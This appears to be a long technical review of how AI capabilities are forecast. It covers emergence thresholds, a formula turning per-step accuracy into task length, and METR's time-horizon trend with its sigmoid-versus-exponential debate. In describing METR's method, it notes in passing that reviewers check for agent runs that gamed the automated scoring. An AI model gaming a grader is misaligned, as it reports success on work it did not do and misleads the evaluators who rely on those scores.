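Transitions that appear in the loss itself are more convincing. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Gu's team attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which it uses to store biographies only when doing so reduces the loss by more than using the same capacity for web text.

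### Forecasting the chance that a run has the skill

If the result depends on the seed, a forecast of a single score can be misleading even when the average is exactly right. In the invented example below, runs that learn a skill score 80% on a test of it, and the others score zero.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chance of learning the skill | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
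| 10^24 | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| 10^25 | 40% | 32% | 0% |
| 10^26 | 70% | 56% | 80% |
| 10^27 | 95% | 76% | 80% |

The average score rises smoothly, and an S-curve would fit it well. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP adds 24 points on average, but a developer who trains one model of each size will never see a 24-point gain. The larger model has a 42% chance of scoring 80 points higher, a 46% chance of scoring the same, and a 12% chance of scoring 80 points lower. A more useful forecast would be that the chance of having the skill rises from 40% to 70%.

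The same effect can make larger models appear worse. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found ranges of model size in which the average score fell as models grew. In those ranges, larger models were less likely to learn the task, but the average score among successful runs never fell.

Estimating such a chance takes many runs. If ten runs all fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Nobody trains ten copies of a leading model, so forecasters have to estimate the chance from smaller models and assume the trend continues.

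Researchers disagree about how much this matters for large models. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites an experiment in which changing one starting parameter by about 10^(−10) had the same effect as choosing all of them again. But a different final model may still have the same abilities. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, report that van der Wal and colleagues compared many training runs and found that abilities usually appeared at similar stages, although a few runs differed substantially. In Baherwani's experiments, too, every run of the two largest models learned to continue the sequence. Chance probably matters most for skills that a model is only just able to learn.

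It also matters less for a broad benchmark. Suppose a test covers 100 equally important skills, and a model has a 70% chance of learning each one. If the chances are independent, the score will nearly always be between 60% and 80%. The benchmark score can therefore be smooth even when it is very uncertain whether the model will learn any particular skill. If many skills depend on one shared mechanism, the model will learn or fail to learn them together, and the score will vary much more.

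### Whether thresholds can be foreseen

Snell and colleagues use finetuning, and Hu and colleagues use repeated sampling (a method called PassUntil), to look for weak signs of an ability in models that appear to lack it. In their tests, neither method's forecasts extended far beyond the scale of the models used to make them.

Berti and colleagues report that in Snell's experiments, models trained on better text gained abilities earlier than similar models trained on worse text. An estimate of the compute needed for an ability therefore depends on the training text used. It is also unclear whether finetuning reveals something a small model has already learned or teaches it the task sooner. If it teaches the task, the forecast depends on the larger model learning in the same way without finetuning.

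The hints that van Adrichem and colleagues gave their models reached much further on school mathematics. Other recent methods help with narrower problems. Patel and colleagues used their proxy metrics, which measure how well a model predicts an expert's solution, to choose among 25 training datasets for a model with a billion parameters. They could rank the datasets using models with only 4 million to 90 million parameters, which took about 10,000 times less compute than an equally good ranking based on the small models' task scores.

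A separate test used a single proxy metric to rank finished models. The metric chosen most often was how frequently a model's top-ranked token matched the expert's, with extra weight on rare tokens. This fits the idea that valuable skills can have little effect on average loss. But choosing the better training text is easier than predicting when an ability will appear.

Another method, by Wu and Lo, separates easy questions from hard ones and fits a curve to each group. Berti and colleagues describe how, on MMLU and other tests, scores on hard questions first got worse as models grew and then improved, while scores on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. The two trends cancelled out, which kept the total score flat until both turned upwards. Wu and Lo's method predicted this later rise better than an ordinary S-curve did. They worked mainly on multiple-choice tests, and sorting the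 questions by difficulty requires results from existing models.

Gu's team gave a formula for how often a single fact must appear before a model learns it. This threshold frequency falls as M^(−(α+1)), where M is the number of parameters and α is the exponent for model size on web text. With Hoffmann's α of 0.339, a model ten times as large would learn facts 22 times rarer. The formula held for invented biographies and for facts from Wikipedia, in several families of models. It shows that a threshold can be sharp and still predictable, at least for a skill as simple as recalling a fact.

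Signals inside a model might give earlier warning than any test score. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually built useful internal features while still failing a task, then suddenly mastered it. Barez and colleagues list similar cases in language models. In one, the parts of a model that retrieve facts formed during a plateau, before its answers improved. But nearly all of this evidence is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, work out how to measure it, then find traces of it in earlier checkpoints. A forecaster would have to know what to measure before any model had the ability.

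### The objection that this is ordinary learning

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object that a sudden rise in a score is not enough to call an ability emergent. As Berti and colleagues explain their argument, in physics and biology the word implies that a system has reorganised itself so that a simpler description predicts its behaviour. For example, the pressure of a gas can be predicted from its temperature and density without tracking the molecules. A language model's ability would similarly count as emergent only if an internal mechanism explained it without reference to individual parameters. Otherwise "emergence" may only mean that the result surprised someone, and the model may have learned the task as gradually as any other.

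Sun and Wang (2025) provide some evidence of gradual learning. They analysed more than 5,000 results from a public leaderboard of language models and found no sharp transition on any of its twelve benchmarks. According to Berti and colleagues, the curves were continuous but often wavy, and gains became unpredictable above a certain size. This is good evidence against a universal size at which abilities suddenly appear. It is weaker evidence about single models, because the leaderboard mixes models with different training data. If each model gained a skill abruptly but at a different size, the average would still be smooth.

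Havlík defends the word "emergent" on philosophical grounds, arguing that an ability such as recognising a cat belongs to a whole network and not to any one neuron, as with the properties of other complex systems. But by that standard, an ability that improves slowly and predictably is also emergent, so the label doesn't help with forecasting.

Krakauer and colleagues are probably right that researchers have used the word "emergence" too loosely. But renaming a threshold like the one in Du's experiments would not make it easier to predict. Their demand for a mechanism is more useful, because a forecaster could look for a known mechanism in smaller models or earlier checkpoints. Baherwani's patching experiments supply one for a few simple tasks. For most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed as emergent, nobody has yet tested whether such a mechanism exists.

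## Converting reliability per step into length of task

A model's score on short questions is a poor guide to how well it will do work that takes hours. Fixing a large program or preparing a report takes many steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. Forecasters therefore need to convert *step accuracy*, the probability that a model gets one step right, into the length of task the model can finish.

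### The horizon formula

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive such a formula from two assumptions. Step accuracy p is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and the model never corrects an error. A task of H steps then succeeds with probability p^H, just as exact match does for an answer of H tokens. Setting p^H equal to the required success rate s and taking logarithms gives

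H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 7 | less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 100 |

When the accuracy per step, p, is close to 1, the task length H at 50% success is roughly 0.69/(1 − p) steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% adds 62 steps, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds another 624.

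This is the main technical argument that diminishing returns in accuracy can mean growing returns in useful work. If the longest task a model can finish doubles with each new model, from 1 step to 32, the formula gives step accuracies of 50, 71, 84, 92, 96 and 98%. On a test of single steps, the gains shrink from 21 points to 2 while task length keeps doubling. Sinha and colleagues add that employers often pay people for their time, so the length of task a model can finish may be a better guide to its economic value than its score on short questions.

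### Convex in accuracy, concave in compute

The formula leaves out the compute needed to raise step accuracy. Suppose that the error rate per step falls with compute C as C^(−0.155), like the reducible loss in the running example, and that step accuracy is 99% at 10^25 FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps gained per 10^25 FLOP added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
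| 10^25 | 99.00% | 69 | |
| 10^26 | 99.30% | 99 | 3.3 |
| 10^27 | 99.51% | 141 | 0.47 |
| 10^28 | 99.66% | 202 | 0.07 |

Ten times as much compute makes tasks only about 1.4 times as long, and doubling their length takes 88 times as much compute. Task length is convex in accuracy, because each further point adds more steps than the last, but concave in compute, because each further unit adds fewer.

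Under this rule, task length grows exponentially over time only if effective compute does, and it stops growing if effective compute stops. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year, as in Ord's figures for Forethought, task length would double about every 22 months.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can keep carrying out a task when they are given the plan and the knowledge it requires. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model only had to carry out the steps, since the words it received served as the plan and the dictionary contained the knowledge.

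The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But even the largest Qwen3 model had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance would have fallen below 50% only around turn 69. Larger models completed many more turns without an error, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink as models grew, though three or four sizes per family are too few to fit a scaling law.

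Accuracy fell as the task went on, which could have happened because the record of earlier turns grew longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced a chosen share of the earlier answers with wrong ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the record had no errors, and it fell further as they added errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, error-free record almost perfectly but still did worse after errors. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*. It may occur because a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes.

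Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less prone to continue a pattern. Leaving their earlier reasoning out of the record may also have helped.

Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once, while R1, a reasoning model from the same developer, could add over 100. The table gives 2025 results at 80% success for some of that year's leading models. The last column applies the horizon formula to them.

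| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn | Implied step accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 completed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its implied accuracy per step was less than 0.2 percentage points higher, a difference that an ordinary single-step test would miss. But the task is artificial, and the researchers regard success on it as necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks, which allow many more actions and often have several correct plans.

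### Whether the risk of failure is constant

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's tests of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Ord measured length in human working time t instead of steps. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute, then

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the time horizon, which now works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

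This curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's logistic formula, with one fewer constant. It makes the horizon at 80% success 32% as long as the horizon at 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 25%. People did better on long tasks than the curve implies. About half succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of 0.4% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%.

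In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant-risk hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

success rate = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

where λ sets the time scale. Risk is constant if k is 1 and falls during the task if k is lower. The estimates were below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Here is what these values imply for a time horizon of one hour:

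| k | Success on a ten-hour task | Longest task at 80% success | Longest task at 99% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (constant risk) | 0.1% | 19 minutes | 52 seconds |
| 0.6 (AI agents) | 6% | 9 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 0.37 (people) | 20% | 3 minutes | 0.04 seconds |

The last column should not be taken literally, since nobody has tested tasks that take 0.04 seconds. Ord points out that the Weibull and logistic curves fit the data almost equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. A 50% horizon therefore gives little information about the length of tasks a model can do very reliably.

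These curves also don't prove that risk falls within a task, because a mix of easier and harder tasks can produce the same pattern even if the risk within each task is constant. Suppose half the tasks of each length have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have one of 100 minutes. The average success rate on 20-minute tasks is then 56%. If all tasks had the same constant risk, the rate on 40-minute tasks would be 31%. It is instead 41%, because the tasks with the 100-minute half-life make up a larger share of the successes as tasks get longer.

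Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates at different task lengths cannot show how the risk of failure changes within a task, since even risk that rises within each task can produce the same curve. Repeated attempts at the same task can help. In Zhao's model, if risk is constant within tasks, the chance of succeeding twice on a one-hour task equals the chance of succeeding once on a two-hour task. For five leading models in an earlier release of METR's data, double successes were more common than constant risk predicts, which suggests that risk rises. The excess could also arise because the time humans take is only a loose measure of a task's difficulty, and in a later release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

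### Correcting errors and compounding them

If a model corrects a share c of its errors before they do lasting harm, only the others count:

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))

If a model gets 99% of steps right, correcting half of its errors raises the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138. Correcting 90% of them raises it to 693 steps, the same as if the model made a tenth as many errors.

Small models seem to correct few of their errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B recovered from 19% of its wrong steps on two tool-use benchmarks, and corrected all of its errors in only 14% of the runs that had any. In the formula, correcting 19% of errors (c = 0.19) lengthens the tasks a model can complete by only 23%.

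Errors can also make later errors more likely, as in the running-sum experiment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4's edits to programs eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder programs may explain part of that difference. When the risk at each step depends on what has already happened, p^H no longer applies, and the chance of completing the task is the product of the separate chances of getting through each step.

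Wang and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of developing one, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the model never recovers from errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% do.

The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats the idea that errors are independent and equally likely at every step as a useful starting assumption but not an established law. In one experiment it describes, models ran a simulated vending-machine business. The more capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. An average risk per step would not describe either the profitable runs or the failed ones well.

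### Steps of unequal difficulty

A long task may contain only a few hard steps. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that a small number of key tokens account for most of the risk of error in a long text, while the context makes the rest nearly certain. The exponent in p^H is then the number of key tokens, which may grow more slowly than the text. If that number is the square root of the text's length, a model with 99% accuracy on key tokens has a 50% chance of getting 69 in a row right, and so of completing a text of about 4,800 tokens.

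Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that equal, independent errors fit long repetitive tasks badly. They tested three models on eight tasks, such as reversing a list, with about 200,000 prompts. In their explanation, small inaccuracies build up until they cross a threshold. One version of their formula is

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r · n²))

where n is the length of the task and r is a noise rate. If accuracy is 50% at 100 steps, this gives 94% at 50 steps and 16% at 200, compared with 71% and 25% under constant risk. The general formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case.

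In some fields, a task's length may be only weakly related to its difficulty, and a time horizon would then mean little. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

### Splitting a task into checkable parts

A model with 99% step accuracy has a 0.1% chance of completing 690 steps without an error. If the model instead does the job in ten parts of 69 steps and repeats each part until it passes a reliable check, each part takes two attempts on average. The job then takes about twice as many steps but nearly always succeeds. This works only if someone can easily check each part and undo a failed attempt, which isn't possible if the attempt included, for example, sending a message to a customer.

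Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting instead of a check. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. They made a separate request to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move, and repeated it until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. They also discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted. If each move has only one plausible wrong answer and the votes are independent, voting replaces p in the horizon formula with

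1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the model gets each step right 99% of the time (p = 99%), the chance of a perfect solution is practically zero without voting, 34% if the winning answer must lead by three votes (k = 3) and 99% if it must lead by four (k = 4). The model's actual error rate was below 1%, and with k = 3 it made every move correctly. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost rises slightly faster than the length of the task.

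The puzzle suited this method unusually well because the researchers knew the steps in advance and gave the model the strategy. Voting also requires that the right answer be more likely than any wrong one and that different attempts not share the same mistakes. In the running-sum experiment, majority voting helped a Gemma3 model only slightly.

### What ten times more compute does to task length

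The 1.4-fold increase in the running example depends on the assumptions behind the horizon formula. The table gives the increase under other assumptions, while still assuming that ten times more compute cuts the error rate per step by 30%.

| Assumption | Increase in task length |
| --- | --- |
| Constant risk, no correction | 1.4 times |
| Tasks differ in difficulty, with constant risk within each | 1.4 times |
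| Risk falls within each task (k = 0.6) | 1.8 times |
| The share of errors corrected rises from 50% to 65% | 2.0 times |
| The number of key steps grows as the square root of length | 2.0 times |
| Voting on every step, with a lead of three votes | 2.9 times |

Task length remains concave in training compute in every row, though enough voting could change that. A lead of seven votes would make tasks 12 times as long if errors stayed independent and the developer paid for the extra attempts.

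Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the relationship from actual models. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where training methods varied little. The time horizon grew with compute roughly as C^0.454, so ten times more compute made it about 2.8 times as long. Several of the assumptions in the table could help explain this, or errors per step may fall faster than the loss. The evidence covers only two families, many of the horizons are inferred from benchmark scores, and the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models.

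If effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the exponent is 0.454, the horizon would double about every seven months, close to the trend METR first measured. Whitfill and colleagues argue that if compute grew at half its past rate, horizons would also grow at half their past rate, because developers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

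## Choosing between a sigmoid and an exponential for progress over time

Growth in effective compute would suggest that time horizons double about every seven months, but they have recently been doubling faster than that. Some forecasters expect this growth in time horizons to continue for years, while others expect it to level off soon. The value of the next few generations of models depends heavily on which forecast is right.

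### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), the original study, combined three collections of tasks: 66 very short software actions, a varied set called HCAST, and RE-Bench, whose machine-learning research problems each take an expert about eight hours. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. A typical task gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For 29% of the 228 tasks in its later suite, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

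An AI agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check for runs that gamed the scoring. METR uses the results to fit the agent's success curve, which gives its horizon. To find the trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons against their release dates. It estimates the horizons without using the release dates, so the method does not build in exponential growth.

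METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it is estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who were new to the code, and someone who knew the project would probably need less time.

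### The trend up to November 2026

| Model | When METR published a result | Horizon at 50% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 293 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 719 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | about 16 hours |
| Best public models, on new tasks | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

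The tasks changed twice over this period, and METR revised some of the figures. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger suite with more long tasks, on which horizons doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161). On the older suite, the doubling time for the same period was 165 days. The choice of tasks can change the estimated doubling time by about a fifth.

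By early 2026 the leading models could do nearly everything in the suite, so their horizons depended on a few hard tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered some recent horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

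*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported results on a new suite with much longer tasks. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and the best public models reached 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers also tested models on work that needs more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

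The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all tasks equally changes every horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the doubling time. METR may have used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

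### The case for a plateau

Ge and colleagues took the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted

h = γ · σ(δ₁ · d + δ₂)

where h is the horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. A logistic curve reaches its inflection at half its ceiling. Their inflection point was 6 June 2025, when the leading horizon was around two hours, so the ceiling must be about four hours.

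They also built a model with two ingredients:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here b is the ability of the base model, and r is the extra ability of models trained to reason before they answer (r is zero for the others). Each follows its own S-curve over time. The base curve's inflection point was 21 November 2024, soon after the first reasoning model came out, and the reasoning curve's was projected for 6 June 2026. In this account, larger models and more data drove the early growth until they became too expensive, and reasoning drove the growth after that. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off, assuming no further breakthrough.

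The ICML conference later published a version as a position paper with a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but the abstract still states the original, more modest aim.

### How the fitting method affects the result

METR measures errors on a logarithmic scale, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues instead fitted their single sigmoid by minimising the squared error in the horizon itself. A curve that puts GPT-4's horizon at eight minutes instead of four adds 16 squared minutes to their total error. Missing GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes by only 10% adds 188. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-5 error would count about a fiftieth as much as the GPT-4 error.

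The models from before 2024 therefore have almost no effect on the fit, which depends mainly on the last few models. Their horizons rose roughly in a straight line on a linear axis. A sigmoid is nearly straight around its inflection point, so the best-fitting sigmoid has its inflection point among those models. Their horizons are also the least certain in absolute terms.

The reported errors are not a fair basis for choosing between the curves, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. The mean squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But the sigmoid has an extra constant, and it was the only curve they fitted to minimise mean squared error. When they replaced the S-curves in the two-ingredient model with exponentials, the error was 2,875. That version can reproduce a plain exponential by making the reasoning term negligible,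 so its much larger error must come from the fitting procedure.

The inflection point also exists only on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, a logistic curve bends downwards from the start, and its growth rate has halved by the inflection point. The sigmoid therefore implies that the doubling time was twice as long by June 2025. But METR estimates a shorter doubling time since 2023 than over the whole period.

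### How the projections have fared

As a rough test against later models, the table below compares the sigmoid's ceiling with three exponentials that start from GPT-5's 137 minutes on 7 August 2025. The tenfold rate comes from *METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 forum post that used METR's January update.

| Curve | 20 February 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sigmoid | at most about 4 hours | at most about 4 hours |
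| Doubling every 196 days | 4.6 hours | 12 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 6.5 hours | 27 hours |
| Tenfold a year | 7.9 hours | 44 hours |
| METR's measurement | 12 hours | up to 27 hours |

The sigmoid was much too low, but so was the exponential with METR's original doubling time. Neither of the faster exponentials was clearly more accurate, since the tenfold rate came closer in February and the 131-day rate in November. A different starting figure for GPT-5 would multiply all three exponentials by the same factor.

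These comparisons are less exact because the task suite changed. Ge and colleagues used the original 170 tasks, the February figure comes from the 228-task suite, and the November figure from the new one. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is only an hour above the sigmoid's ceiling, so that result alone would be weak evidence against the sigmoid. But all the later results are above the ceiling, most of them far above it.

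The two-ingredient model did better because it allowed growth to continue into 2026. If it matched an exponential with a 196-day doubling time, its horizon in June 2026 would have been just under seven hours. Its reasoning factor could at most double after that, so unless the base model still had a lot of growth left, the ceiling would have been around 14 hours, about half of what METR measured in November. The new tasks might account for some of that difference, but Mythos Preview had already reached about 16 hours on the old suite. These results are strong evidence against a plateau in 2026 but do not rule out a later one.

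### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Suppose an exponential and a logistic curve start with the same growth rate. If the exponential has reached e and the logistic curve's ceiling is H, the logistic curve has reached

h = e / (1 + e/H)

A logistic sigmoid with current value h and ceiling H falls short of the exponential that matches its early growth by a fraction h/H. The gap is therefore 1% when the sigmoid is at 1% of its ceiling, and 10% when it is at 10%. Data from well below the ceiling contain almost no information about where the ceiling is.

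In the invented example below, horizons start by doubling every four months. A forecaster has data up to month 12 and considers three curves.

| Month | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling of 570 hours | Logistic, ceiling of 57 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −12 | 0.125 hours | 0.125 hours | 0.125 hours |
| 0 | 1.00 hours | 1.00 hours | 0.98 hours |
| 12 | 8.0 hours | 7.9 hours | 7.0 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 58 hours | 30 hours |
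| 36 | 512 hours | 270 hours | 51 hours |

At month 12, the exponential and the lower logistic curve differ by only 12%, far less than the uncertainty in any leading model's horizon. By month 24, the lower curve has passed its inflection point, but the twofold gap would still fit easily inside an interval like the one for Opus 4.6. At month 36, the two curves differ tenfold.

METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic trend, which is that small differences in early data can lead to very different ceilings. It also calls the logistic curve a poor fit because time horizons show no sign of slowing. This objection applies only to logistic curves with a low ceiling, because one with a very high ceiling would fit the data as well as an exponential.

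### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

Every individual method of improving models may run into limits while overall progress stays exponential. Suppose developers introduce one new method a year, and each eventually multiplies time horizons by eight. Each method's effect on the logarithm of the horizon follows an S-curve, which takes about 13 months to go from 10% to 90% of its total. With t in years and the sum running over the methods i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the horizon follows

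log₂ h = constant + Σ 3 · σ(4(t − i))

Once several methods are under way, growth varies only between 2.6 and 3.4 doublings a year, or one doubling every 3.5 to 4.7 months. This would look like a steady exponential in METR's data.

If new methods stop arriving, progress slows with very little warning. Halfway through the last S-curve, horizons are still doubling 3.2 times a year, but a year later they double only 0.2 times a year.

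Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a different model, which multiplies together a fixed number of S-curves that all grow from the start. Growth is fastest at the beginning, slows each time a curve passes its inflection point, and ends after the last one does. It can never speed up, so this model poorly describes progress after 2023. Their two-ingredient model avoids this problem because its reasoning term switches on only when reasoning models appear.

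Some argue that we need knowledge of the field to tell whether another breakthrough is coming. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the fast growth to reinforcement learning and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable fraction of compute. Growth would slow because the compute used for reinforcement learning could no longer increase much faster than total training compute. The slowdown had not appeared in METR's November figures, though the forecast has another year to run.

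Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's review of internal data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the review.

### Capability has no natural unit

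The index that rises in a nearly straight line in Lewis's comparison is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI builds it from dozens of benchmarks with the formula

score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The constant α is the benchmark's *discrimination*, or how sharply scores rise with capability. Fitting all the scores together gives an estimate of C for every model, even though few models have been run on every benchmark. The scale is a convention. GPT-5 scores 150 on the current index but scored 2.7 on an earlier version, so it makes no sense to say that one model is 10% more capable than another on this index.

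METR's formula has almost the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of C and the logarithm of task length in place of D. If the two methods rank models in much the same way, the ECI will be roughly a logarithm of the time horizon, so linear growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to alarm about Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon by pointing out that the model was close to the existing trend on the ECI. He calls the ECI the broader measure in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, but some of the contrast comes from the different scales of the two measures.

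Lewis points out that measuring capability in minutes has odd consequences. The 426 minutes gained from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would count as more progress than all earlier progress in AI combined. Lewis suggests that the exponential may reflect people more than AI, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder relative to that person's ability. A task's length also depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its contractors at tasks taken from METR's code.

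The ECI has a similar weakness. Its intervals depend on assuming that every benchmark follows the same logistic shape. Other shapes could also fit the scores, and they would stretch some parts of the scale more than others but hardly change the order of the models.

The same proportional increase in time horizon does not seem to be equally hard for AI systems at every task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* replaces METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and log task length with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Part of the fast growth up to early 2025 could therefore have come from crossing this easier range. That can't explain the later growth from about one hour to more than ten, where the curve is close to straight. The paper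 does not dispute the exponential trend.

Lewis accepts that hours are slightly better for an economic forecast, because employers pay for them. But Lewis thinks horizons are only loosely related to economic usefulness, and that prices and other economic measures are the least bad guide.

### Whether progress accelerated in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to the early part of each series, predicted the later results, then added one more observation and repeated this. They judged the curves mainly by prediction error over the following six months.

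Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. For time horizons, this means that growth shifted from one exponential to a faster one. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the study could not estimate the growth rate precisely. WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

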